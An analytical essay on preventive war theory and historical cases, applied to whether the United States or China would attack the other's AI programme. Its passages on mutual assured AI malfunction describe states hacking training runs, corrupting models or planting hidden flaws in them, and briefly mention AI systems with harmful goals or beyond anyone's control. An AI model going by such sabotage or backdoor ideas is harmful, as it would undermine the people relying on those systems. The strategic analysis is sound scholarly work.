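To keep the peace, a rising state can offer its rival no more than what there is to divide at the time. If its strength grows slowly, it can spread its concessions over many years. Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two states together would save by not fighting.

Slow shifts in power can also cause war if they last long enough, as Colin Krainin showed in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017). Both results appear in a version of Powell's model with invented numbers. The prize now comes every year forever, a war destroys a tenth of everything that follows, and the declining state makes the offers. The rising state's chance of victory grows from 0.3 to 0.8, either in one year or by 0.05 a year for ten years. The table gives the value of war and peace to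 the declining state, in units of one year's prize.

| Time taken by the rise | Value of next year relative to this year | War now | Best lasting peace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.9 | 6.3 | 3.5 | War |
| Ten years | 0.9 | 6.3 | 7.0 | Peace |
| One year | 0.98 | 31.5 | 14.7 | War |
| Ten years | 0.98 | 31.5 | 20.6 | War |

Spreading the rise over ten years keeps the peace when governments care less about the future, but not when they care more, because ten years of generous payments cannot make up for a permanently weak position. A single rise of 0.05 would still be harmless even when they care more. Greater concern for the future therefore leads to war here, although far-sighted leaders are usually reassuring in international politics.

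The threshold for war depends heavily on how the model is built. In the two-period case above, war begins once the rising state expects its chance of winning to reach about 0.64. In Fearon's original version, the prize recurs forever, the rising state makes the offers, and war costs a fixed sum. His condition for war is δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)², where δ corresponds to *d* and *c* is again the declining state's cost. With the same numbers, a rise from 0.3 to 0.34 is enough to cause war. The models explain why a power shift is dangerous, but nobody can use them to calculate how fast a real rival can safely grow.

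A shift in power can also be hard to classify as fast or slow. A railway or a weapon may take years to build and add little to a state's strength until it is finished. In *Preventive War*, Levy gives the example of the trans-Siberian railway. Japan feared that the railway would sharply increase the forces Russia could send to East Asia, and this fear contributed to Japan's decision to attack in 1904.

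### Arming in secret

In all these calculations, power shifts by itself, as it does when one economy outgrows another. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large, rapid shifts happen because a government decides to arm. If so, a rival can try to deter that government from arming by threatening to attack.

In their model, state T chooses whether to pay *k* for new weapons that will be ready in the next period. T expects wT(0) from a war without them and wT(1) from a war with them. Its rival, D, expects wD(0) from attacking before they are ready. If T is arming, D gets unmistakable evidence of it with probability *p*ₛ. If D gets no such evidence, T may not be arming or may have hidden its work. D then either offers T a settlement or attacks. There is peace if any of three conditions holds.

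| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ[wT(1) − wT(0)] ≤ *k* | The weapons are not worth their price to T |
| δ[wT(1) − wT(0)] ≤ 1 − wT(0) − wD(0) | Stopping the weapons is not worth a war to D |
| (1 − *p*ₛ)δ[wT(1) − wT(0)] ≤ *k* | D is so likely to notice that T does not try |

If T cannot hide anything, *p*ₛ is 1 and the last condition always holds. T knows that D would attack as soon as T began to arm, so T does not arm, and D has no reason to attack.

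Secrecy removes this protection. Suppose that wT(0) is 0.3, wT(1) is 0.8, wD(0) is 0.5, δ is 0.8 and *k* is 0.1. The weapons are then worth 0.4 to T, more than their price of 0.1 and more than the 0.2 that a war would waste, so peace depends on detection. D needs at least a 75 per cent chance of noticing. With a lower chance, if D attacked only on firm evidence, T would take the risk and arm. If D always attacked, T would gain nothing by arming, and D would be attacking for no reason. Neither course is stable, so in equilibrium each side keeps the other guessing. T arms some of the time, and D sometimes attacks without evidence. The formulas in Debs and Monteiro's appendix give these figures for the example:

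| D's chance of noticing (*p*ₛ) | T arms | D attacks | Share of attacks on a T that is not arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Never | Never | None |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| 20% | 56% | 72% | 42% |

D attacks more often, and is wrong more often, as its intelligence gets worse. Real governments do not choose between war and peace at random, but the percentages can represent each side's uncertainty about the other.

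More surprisingly, the longer preventive wars keep T disarmed, the larger the share of them that D launches against states that are not arming. T has more to fear from such a war and so arms less often, but D still has to attack on suspicion sometimes to keep T from cheating.

D could instead pay T not to arm. In the indefinitely repeated version of the model, this sometimes fails even when both governments are very patient. The more D has to pay, the more it would save by attacking and disarming T instead.

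### Germany's fear of Russia before 1914

Before the First World War, German leaders feared that Russia would soon be too strong to fight. Russia was rebuilding its army after losing to Japan in 1905, and a programme that became law in the summer of 1914 would have enlarged its peacetime forces by about 40 per cent by 1917. French loans were paying for railways that would bring those forces to the German border sooner. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready to fight, so a Russian army that reached the border sooner could ruin the plan even if the two armies' relative strength changed only gradually.

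The generals openly discussed a preventive war. At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, Moltke, the chief of the general staff, called war unavoidable and said "the sooner the better". In the spring of 1914 he urged the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, to arrange a war before Russia finished rearming. Jagow later recalled that he had refused. Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor, also worried about Russia's growth, and in July he was willing to back Austria-Hungary at the risk of a general war.

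A settlement would have required Russia to promise not to exploit its future strength in the Balkans, where it could threaten the survival of Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy, whatever Russian leaders had intended in 1914.

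Yet the power shift does not explain the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria-Hungary punish Serbia. Fearon concludes that fear of the future made them much more willing to risk war, but that other causes, such as misjudging Russia's resolve, also contributed. Copeland gives the fear more weight and believes that Germany wanted a continental war. Germany's decision not to attack in 1905 counts against his view, because it had a far better chance of winning then than in 1914. Russia was losing a war to Japan and facing a revolution at home.

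### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

It is hard to imagine a clearer case of a coming power shift than the one the United States faced after 1945. It had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union did not, but officials in Washington knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own, putting American cities at risk for the first time.

Some people proposed using force, or threatening it, to keep other countries from getting atomic weapons. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a truly realistic United States would not let any country outside its firm alliances make them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of the bomb. An article in Military Strategy Magazine lists strong voices for attack, shifting power and fear of the future among the factors behind preventive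 attacks since ancient Greece.

The American government first tried a bargain, the Baruch Plan of 1946. An international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were operating. The Soviet government wanted the bombs banned before any controls began. The talks failed because neither side trusted the other enough to give up its own protection first, and the same lack of trust makes preventive war tempting.

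President Truman did not attack the Soviet Union, in large part because of the military balance. The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, with few aircraft able to carry them. It had also sent most of its wartime army home, while Soviet troops were well placed to overrun western Europe. A Pentagon committee reported in May 1949 that dropping all the bombs in the existing war plan would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. An attack would therefore have started a long war in Europe. It might only have delayed the Soviet bomb, since American planners did not know where all the nuclear facilities were.

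American leaders also thought they had more time. On 20 September 1949 the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, although the Soviet Union had tested one on 29 August. By the time the threat felt urgent, the best moment to prevent it had passed. An American policy review in April 1950 rejected preventive war as repugnant to the public and unlikely to succeed. That September Truman publicly called such wars a weapon of dictators. His moral objection was probably sincere, but we cannot tell from this case how much it mattered, because the military prospects were also poor.

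### China's nuclear programme in the 1960s

President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would dominate its neighbours and take greater risks. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also studied air strikes, and discussed sabotage with the Nationalist Chinese government in Taiwan.

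Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against all of these. He expected a small Chinese arsenal to make little difference to the military balance, because the United States would still be able to destroy China and Chinese leaders knew it. He also thought a strike would delay the programme by a few years at most, and that the United States might not find every site. In the terms of Debs and Monteiro's model, his view was that the bomb would add little to what China could expect from a war and that an attack would not keep China disarmed for long.

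On 15 September 1964, seven weeks before a presidential election, President Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They were still willing to consider joint action with the Soviet Union, but its ambassador made clear that his government took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on 16 October. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium, but the debris showed that it used enriched uranium. A strike based on their understanding of the programme might therefore have left an important part intact.

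By 1969 the Soviet government had more reason to worry. In March, Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, on their border. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington, Boris Davydov, asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. The Soviet government also sounded out its allies about an attack. The Nixon administration let it be known that it opposed one.

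Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders meant to strike or only to frighten China into negotiating. The threat did frighten Chinese leaders, who agreed to talks about the border and left Beijing in October for fear of a surprise attack. A Soviet strike would have been much riskier than an American strike in 1964, because China now had a few nuclear weapons that might survive and could have fought a very long war along the Soviet border. The threats also helped bring the Soviet Union's two main rivals together, by helping to persuade Mao Zedong to seek better relations with the United States. Mao received Nixon in Beijing in 1972.

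### Iraq in 2003

The American government feared that Iraq was secretly rebuilding its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and might one day use them or pass them to terrorists. It had some reason for suspicion, because inspectors had found after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's nuclear programme was far larger than Western intelligence agencies had known. After that discovery, a lack of evidence for weapons no longer seemed a strong sign that Iraq had none.

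In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, although the State Department's analysts disagreed. United Nations inspectors returned in November, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that they had found no sign that the programme had been revived. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. Their own investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stocks of banned weapons. Saddam Hussein had left some doubt about this, partly to deter Iran.

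Debs and Monteiro use the invasion to illustrate their theory, and it fits well in several respects. The evidence was ambiguous, American leaders expected a quick and easy victory, and Iraq was not arming. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had warned in 2002 against waiting for a "smoking gun" that might turn out to be a mushroom cloud, which is the same reasoning state D follows when it attacks without firm evidence.

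The theory explains the timing of the 2003 invasion less well. Inspectors were working in Iraq, and a few more months would have improved the evidence at little military risk. A government concerned only with hidden weapons should have wanted to wait. Levy writes that American leaders used fear of an Iraqi bomb as a main rationale for war in both 1991 and 2003, but a public rationale is not always the motive. Removing Saddam Hussein had been official American policy since 1998, and some officials hoped that a democratic Iraq would change the whole region.

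The cost of containment might also have played a part. Powell describes how a state may choose war because keeping up its defences forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. Containing Iraq required air patrols, troops in the Gulf and sanctions that other governments increasingly wanted to end. If American leaders expected containment to last for decades and a war to be over in weeks, they could have thought even a moderate threat worth eliminating.

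On the evidence alone, the case for preventive war was stronger against North Korea than against Iraq. North Korea expelled international inspectors in December 2002 and withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month, which were far clearer signs of arming than the United States had from Iraq. But North Korean artillery could bombard Seoul, the South Korean capital, within minutes. The United States chose negotiations, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

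## Whether the United States or China would attack the other's AI programme

North Korea's threat to Seoul helped deter an American attack. China and the United States could do far worse to each other, because each has nuclear missiles that can reach the other's cities. Some American analysts still want their government to study an attack on China's AI programme. One is Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama. His *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the government rehearse a decision to block a Chinese AGI project, including what would trigger it and which methods to use.

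Stokes discusses options from cyberattacks to air strikes. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes his suggestion that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He considers strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. 华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) reports that the arms analyst William Hartung called the idea extremely reckless. Data centres are already targets in other wars. Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

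A government would be most tempted to attack if it expected its rival's AI to leave it defenceless. To do that to a nuclear-armed state, the rival would need a way to destroy or block the weapons that state would use to retaliate. Fearon, whose work explains why rivals fail to reach bargains, doubts that AI could provide one. He makes his case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

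### Finding submarines

Navies search for submarines mainly by sound, because seawater absorbs light and radio waves. Modern missile submarines are very quiet, and waves, ships and animals fill the sea with noise. AI could help to pick out a faint engine sound from this noise, or to combine readings from thousands of cheap sensors, but it cannot recover sounds that do not reach a sensor.

Some detectors instead measure how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. That disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so a detector 1,000 times as sensitive works at only ten times the range. If a detector works at 500 metres today, the improved one would reach 5 kilometres and cover about 80 square kilometres of sea. A navy would need more than 60,000 of them to watch a patrol area of 5 million square kilometres all at once.

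An attacker must also know where every submarine is at the same moment. Ten hours after a navy loses contact with a submarine moving at 20 kilometres an hour, the submarine could be anywhere in an area of about 125,000 square kilometres. Suppose eight submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of tracking each one when it wants to strike. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 66 per cent chance of tracking all eight, and a single missed submarine could destroy many cities.

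Better sensors threaten China more than the United States. China has fewer missile submarines, and they must pass American and allied sensors to reach the open Pacific. To protect them, it could keep more of them at sea, use decoys that imitate their sound, or hold them in defended waters near its coast. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that countries could hide missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies cannot follow. Lake Qinghai is only about 30 metres deep, so it would not hide them well.

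### Finding missiles on trucks

Russia, China and North Korea carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks. Radar satellites can detect the trucks through cloud and at night, but not inside tunnels or behind steep hills. A satellite in low orbit also soon passes out of view, and if the next one arrives half an hour later, a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour may be 30 kilometres away. A much larger fleet of satellites, with AI to read the images, could cut the gap to a minute and the distance to one kilometre.

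The truck can still move while the attacker's missile is in flight. If the flight takes ten minutes and the missile cannot change course, the truck may be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was at launch, an area of about 310 square kilometres. If a warhead wrecks any truck within 4 kilometres, an area of about 50 square kilometres, the attacker needs at least six warheads for each truck and 600 for a hundred trucks. Nine convincing decoys for each real truck would raise that to 6,000, more than any country deploys today. The number would be lower if rough ground confined trucks to roads, or if AI could steer warheads towards a moving target.

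A surprise attack in peacetime would be easier. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale points out that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons whose locations an attacker already knows. AI could still help find most of the launchers after they disperse, but pimpale accepts that a defender can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. Keeping some launchers on the road every day would also help the defender, though it would cost more and make accidents more likely.

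### Shooting down the survivors

An attacker that could shoot down the surviving missiles would not need to find every submarine and truck, but current American defences could not reliably shoot them down. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If their failures are independent, four interceptors fired at one warhead would stop it about 96 per cent of the time. At four per warhead, 44 interceptors are enough for only 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 is 63 per cent.

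To be 99 per cent sure of stopping 20 warheads, the United States would need about 200 such interceptors. It would need 2,000 if each warhead travelled with nine decoys that American sensors could not distinguish from warheads. Decoys work well in space because, without air to slow it, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead.

Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile while its engine was still burning, before it released its decoys. pimpale imagines about 100,000 of them, which AI would make affordable by automating design and production. At any moment, most would be too far from a given launch to reach the missile in time. Suppose an engine burns for three minutes, the defence takes one minute to react, and an interceptor can cover 500 kilometres in the other two. It can then reach about one 650th of the Earth's surface. If the orbits covered the globe evenly, about 150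 of the 100,000 would be close enough to any one launch.

That could be enough against a lone submarine. If it fired 20 missiles at once, the defence could take seven shots at each, with a 93 per cent chance of stopping them all. But if a state launched 300 missiles from one region, half would face no interceptor. A defence in space would therefore be most useful to a state that had already destroyed most of its enemy's missiles. Soviet leaders feared that Reagan's programme would be used this way in the 1980s. A state facing such a defence could shoot down some of the satellites or use weapons that stay below them, such as cruise missiles and Russia's Poseidon torpedo.

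### Fearon's case that deterrence survives

Fearon objects to assuming that AI could do anything physics allows, because no policy could then protect anyone. He asks instead what even a superintelligence could not do. It could not predict which plan a general would choose by tossing a coin in private. It also could not test a disarming strike, which depends on thousands of steps all working the first time. Better simulations would not solve this, because leaders would have no similar attacks to check the forecast against.

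Defenders can also respond in many ways. They can disconnect nuclear command systems from outside networks and program missiles before launch so there is no signal to hijack. Fearon suggests that if missile defences became nearly perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's territory or leave them on the seabed.

A much richer country cannot safely invade a nuclear-armed one as long as retaliation remains possible. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from conquest. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more may prevail. If he is right, even an enormous economic lead would shift power much less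 than it takes to make a declining state attack.

He does expect AI to matter in conventional war. It might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But he thinks it would generally favour defenders, because attackers must cross open ground under more accurate fire. If both sides could break into each other's military networks, neither could be sure its own weapons would work, and both might hesitate to start a war. He would be more worried if only one side could do this.

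pimpale thinks a state with better AI could outrun these defences. Each time the defender found a countermeasure, the attacker would find an answer sooner, and it might be ready to strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. Its missiles could arrive from nearby submarines or from orbit in less than ten minutes, while the defender's leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the attack and order a response.

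In two to five years, a country could dig tunnels, build decoys and keep more trucks on the road, though it could not design a new submarine. That is also very little time to manufacture and launch 100,000 interceptors. pimpale suggests disguising weapons in orbit as a data centre, which would require years of successful deception. Fearon therefore has the better argument about whether a leader could ever trust a disarming strike.

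Fearon is less reassuring about the years in which each side is adapting, when he expects that efforts to restore second-strike capability could bring new dangers. A nuclear bomb hidden near a rival's port, for example, might restore deterrence, but its discovery during a crisis could start a war. Fearon thinks a planned attack out of nowhere is unlikely, and worries more that in a crisis each side would fear the other's first strike.

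### What leaders would have to believe

Even if Fearon is right about the technology, leaders may not agree. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another chapter in the collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is the fullest study of this problem. It examines which conditions make preventive war more likely, applies them to AGI and works through three scenarios.

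The table lists the beliefs that would make an attack most likely, according to a passage from the study quoted in the newsletter Import AI. It also gives a reason to doubt each belief.

| What leaders believe about AGI | Why it makes an attack more tempting | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It will cause explosive economic growth | The rival will be able to outspend everyone | Factories, power plants and experiments take time |
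| It will give a decisive military advantage | The rival could dictate terms | A nuclear-armed state can still retaliate |
| Change will be rapid | There will be no time to catch up or negotiate | Armed forces are slow to adopt new technology |
| The first country will keep its advantage | Losing the race once means losing for good | Spies, departing staff and published research spread knowledge |

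Only a leader who expects the American lead to be large, sudden and lasting has a strong reason to attack before it arrives. A government that expects a huge but temporary lead can plan to copy the technology, and one that expects a permanent but small lead can accept it.

Suppose Chinese leaders would lose 100 units if American AI left them defenceless and 300 in a nuclear war. An attack on the American programme would prevent the first outcome half the time. If they put the chance of becoming defenceless at *p* and the chance that their attack leads to nuclear war at *n*, attacking makes sense only if

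0.5 × 100 × *p* > 300 × *n*

or *p* > 6*n*. At a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war, they would attack only if they thought they had more than a 30 per cent chance of becoming defenceless. At a 20 per cent risk they would never attack, however pessimistic they were about American AI. Two leaders with the same intelligence reports could therefore make opposite choices because one put *p* at 10 per cent and the other at 50.

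Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that an attack is more likely when a state wants to preserve its monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent a rival from gaining one. They repeat both findings in a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. A likely reason for the second finding is that a country with AGI would know what the technology could do and might have new weapons, while a country without it would have to guess what AGI could do and attack a stronger opponent. The United States did not attack to preserve its nuclear monopoly, which is a reason for caution about this finding.

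The study also creates a problem for government advisers. Import AI asks whether experts should tell leaders how powerful AGI might be, since leaders who believed them would have more reason to attack. Not telling them seems worse, because they could then learn about it suddenly from an alarmed general. Advisers could at least explain the doubts in the last column as carefully as the dangers.

China's leaders may not hold these beliefs. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for them but does not guide Chinese AI work as it guides Silicon Valley's. He also argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might not always succeed.

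### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the fear of attacks on AI programmes could keep the peace. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They predict that rivals will sabotage any state that tries to dominate the world with AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed itself. They believe MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

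A saboteur could begin by hacking into a training run or corrupting a model so that it failed. If this did not work, it could damage a data centre, its power supply or the factories that make its chips. Missile strikes would be a last resort. The threat of these attacks is meant to deter any single state from racing ahead to superintelligence, whether the fear is that the state would control the system or that it would be beyond anyone's control.

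According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and to sabotage it. Seeing matters more here than in nuclear deterrence, where a state with a second-strike capability can wait. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival finishes, because afterwards the rival may be too strong to stop. A state whose intelligence is a year late therefore can't deter its rival by threatening sabotage.

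*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out three conditions for the argument to hold when the United States leads. China must expect American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. China must then sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months. Finally, the United States must back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney puts the chances at about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming the earlier conditions are met, which gives about 25 per cent for all three.

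These probabilities are one analyst's guesses, but multiplying them shows how someone could think each step more likely than not and still expect MAIM to fail. The steps also influence each other, as Delaney notes, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate forcefully.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the AI race as a series of games. Root ends by adding dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or AI systems with harmful goals, which could give rivals a reason to cooperate on limiting the spread of AI.

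### How well the threat would work

The first difficulty is that nobody has defined the point at which a rival should attack. AI improves gradually, without a marker as clear as a nuclear explosion. The United States could add a little computing power each month and never give China an obvious reason to act on one day rather than the next. One proposed threshold is the moment when AI begins to improve itself without much human help, but METR's study of Anthropic suggests that this change is also gradual.

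Delaney collects replies to this and other objections, drawing partly on a response by Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja. One is that vague threats can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the possibility makes Russia more careful. China could also start with minor sabotage and escalate, so that the United States would learn where the limits were.

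The comparison with aircraft is imperfect, because both sides can see where an aircraft is, whereas an American company might not know which of its experiments had alarmed China. The sabotage that is hardest to detect is the least likely to start a war, but it is also the least effective warning, because the company's engineers might blame a failed training run on their own mistakes.

A state could also put its computers out of a rival's reach by burying data centres or spreading training across many sites. Supporters of MAIM answer that AI computing is highly concentrated today, and that moving it would take so much time and money that the rival might catch up. Kaplan's disclosures about Anthropic make this less convincing, because most of the company's 2026 models took no more computing power than about 29,000 chips could supply in 100 days. A government could fit that many chips into a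 few protected buildings, though running millions of copies of a finished model would still need far more chips.

Better protection of AI projects could also make the threat of attack more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain. China might even strike while American data centres were still exposed, just as a declining state might attack before its rival grows stronger.

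Sabotage might not achieve much either. A model is a file, so its owner can keep copies elsewhere, and engineers remember how they built it. In 2009 and 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, but Iran replaced them and went on to enrich more uranium than before. If the United States were eight months ahead and a Chinese attack set it back six, China would still be two months behind, and the United States would be more hostile and have a strong reason to speed up.

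Delaney offers two replies. The first is that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely announce that it had, and the American military might then not dare to use them. This is clever and would cost little. The second, an extreme case, is that China could explode a few nuclear weapons high above the United States, creating a pulse that would damage power grids and electronics over a huge area and might set AI back by years. That amounts to nuclear war, and the United States would probably treat it that way.

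Escalation is the most serious objection. As far as is publicly known, the missiles China could use to hit data centres on the American mainland are nuclear. American officers who saw them coming could not tell whether they carried conventional warheads, and would have only minutes to guess. China might instead turn to unattributed sabotage or assassination. Mueller describes such attacks as difficult to deter because the victim may not know whom to punish. The victim could also retaliate against the wrong country.

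Supporters reply that China would begin with hacking rather than missiles, and that states already hack each other constantly without going to war. They also argue that the American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning at AI. They add that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own, which would make it easier for an American president to agree to a joint slowdown. This is a reasonable account of how two cautious governments might behave, but it is weaker if an attack kills Americans or if a president thinks that giving in to sabotage would invite more.

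MAIM works only if each country leaves its AI vulnerable. Delaney notes that people who favour it should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should oppose the strictest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see inside. Criminals and spies could exploit the same weaknesses to steal the models. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from RAND's newsletter on AGI, rejects using threats of preventive attack to keep the peace and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

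### Riding out an attack

David Frelinger and Karl Mueller (2026) make the case for resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Nuclear planners say that a force with a second-strike capability can ride out an attack. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to protect its AI industry so that it too could ride out an attack, and to develop defences against new weapons that a rival's AI might produce.

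They aim to ensure that the United States avoids disaster whoever gets to AGI first, and still has choices afterwards. They do not propose to win the race or to slow it down. If data centres, power supplies and nuclear forces could all survive an attack, a rival would gain less by attacking, and American leaders could treat news of a Chinese breakthrough as a serious problem rather than an emergency.

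This seems a better basis for policy than MAIM because it depends less on guessing a rival's thresholds and reduces the damage if deterrence fails. The drawback, familiar to nuclear planners, is that China could see protected data centres and better missile defences as preparation for an American bid for dominance, since a country planning one would want both. Protecting submarines and command systems is less ambiguous than protecting the computers used to train a state's most advanced AI.

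Resilience also takes years to build. A government could make the transition less dangerous by starting with cheap measures such as spare electrical transformers, copies of important models at separate sites, and backup communications. Replacing the world's main source of advanced chips would take much longer.

### Taiwan's chip factories

One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, the majority of them in Taiwan. These chips include the Nvidia processors that American companies use to train AI. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. A war there could therefore damage the American AI programme even without an attack on data centres in the United States.

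Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies have 100 units of computing power and add 100 a year, while Chinese companies have 15 and add 15, mostly from factories at home. After two years of peace, the United States would have 300 and China 45, a ratio of nearly seven to one. If a war stopped production in Taiwan and cut American additions to 10 a year, the totals would be 120 and 45. The American lead would shrink to less than three to one but not disappear, because chips already in American data centres would keep working.

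China could cut off these chips by blockading Taiwan, without attacking American soil. That might look less dangerous than a missile strike on a data centre, but it could still draw in the American navy, and China's own economy would suffer from the loss of Taiwanese chips. A blockade would also seem too late to a Chinese leader who believed that AGI was only months away, because it would cut off future chips but not existing ones. A leader who expected a long contest would have a stronger reason to attack Taiwan.

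Taiwan's chip factories would not be the main reason for a war. China's claim to the island is much older than the AI industry, and an invasion would probably ruin the factories or leave them without the foreign machines, materials and engineers they need. China would therefore be more likely to deny the chips to the United States than to gain them for itself.

The factories also give the United States a reason to defend Taiwan. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, and each new American plant reduces the harm a blockade could do to American AI, but may also make Chinese leaders wonder whether the United States would still fight for the island. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, lists Taiwan among the flashpoints that make an AI race more dangerous. If fighting had already begun there, attacks on data centres would seem less extraordinary.

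### Whether faster progress would be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks rivals are most likely to misjudge each other when systems are almost AGI and nobody yet knows what AGI can do, because each side can imagine the worst about the other's progress. She argues that it might therefore help to get through this period quickly. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises as they learned to live with nuclear weapons.

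Kreps also expects AGI to help. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and what might follow. If both sides ran similar simulations, they might agree on the likely consequences of a move even if they disagreed about other things. She imagines governments and companies running their own systems, with common rules for testing them, rather than a single system under the United Nations.

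She assumes that governments can observe some of each other's progress through test results, computing power and published details of models, and that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage, writing in the same collection, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and governments in a hurry neglect safety and security, and a state that believes its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear forces may feel it has to strike first.

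They disagree partly about how much a faster transition would raise the yearly risk. If a slow transition takes 20 years with a 2 per cent chance of a major crisis each year, the chance of at least one is 33 per cent. A three-year transition would be safer only if its yearly risk stayed below about 12.6 per cent, roughly six times as high. Nobody knows the actual yearly risks, but Kreps's idea is more plausible than it first sounds.

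However, the calculation counts every crisis as equally bad, even though a crisis in a three-year transition would leave governments less time to recover and change course. It also assumes the danger ends once AGI arrives, but Burdette and Demelash expect a country with a monopoly to be the more likely attacker.

Kreps's argument depends more on openness than on speed, and the two may not go together. A government that sees its rival racing has more reason to hide its own work. Kreps recognises this when she compares the choice to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by keeping secrets while the other is open. American companies already have stronger models than the ones they sell. If they kept those models to themselves while progress accelerated, Chinese leaders would know less about American capabilities and have less time to react to them.

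## How far the historical comparisons carry

People who write about AI and war often cite July 1914, the missile gap or the American nuclear monopoly. These cases are memorable, so they can persuade readers without showing that AI would have the same effects.

### What makes a comparison useful

A historical comparison is useful if whatever caused trouble in the past could cause it again. In July 1914, generals feared that they would lose ground with each day they waited to mobilize. That case is relevant to AI if a government would also lose something important by waiting, such as missiles that a faster enemy could destroy. New technology and anxious leaders in both periods are not enough to make it relevant.

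For a comparison to hold, the surrounding conditions also have to be similar. Fear of a missile gap faded because satellites could photograph launchers, but they cannot photograph trained models. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, but it had few bombs and would have faced a long war in Europe. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence of what a government would do if it could disarm its rival quickly and reliably.

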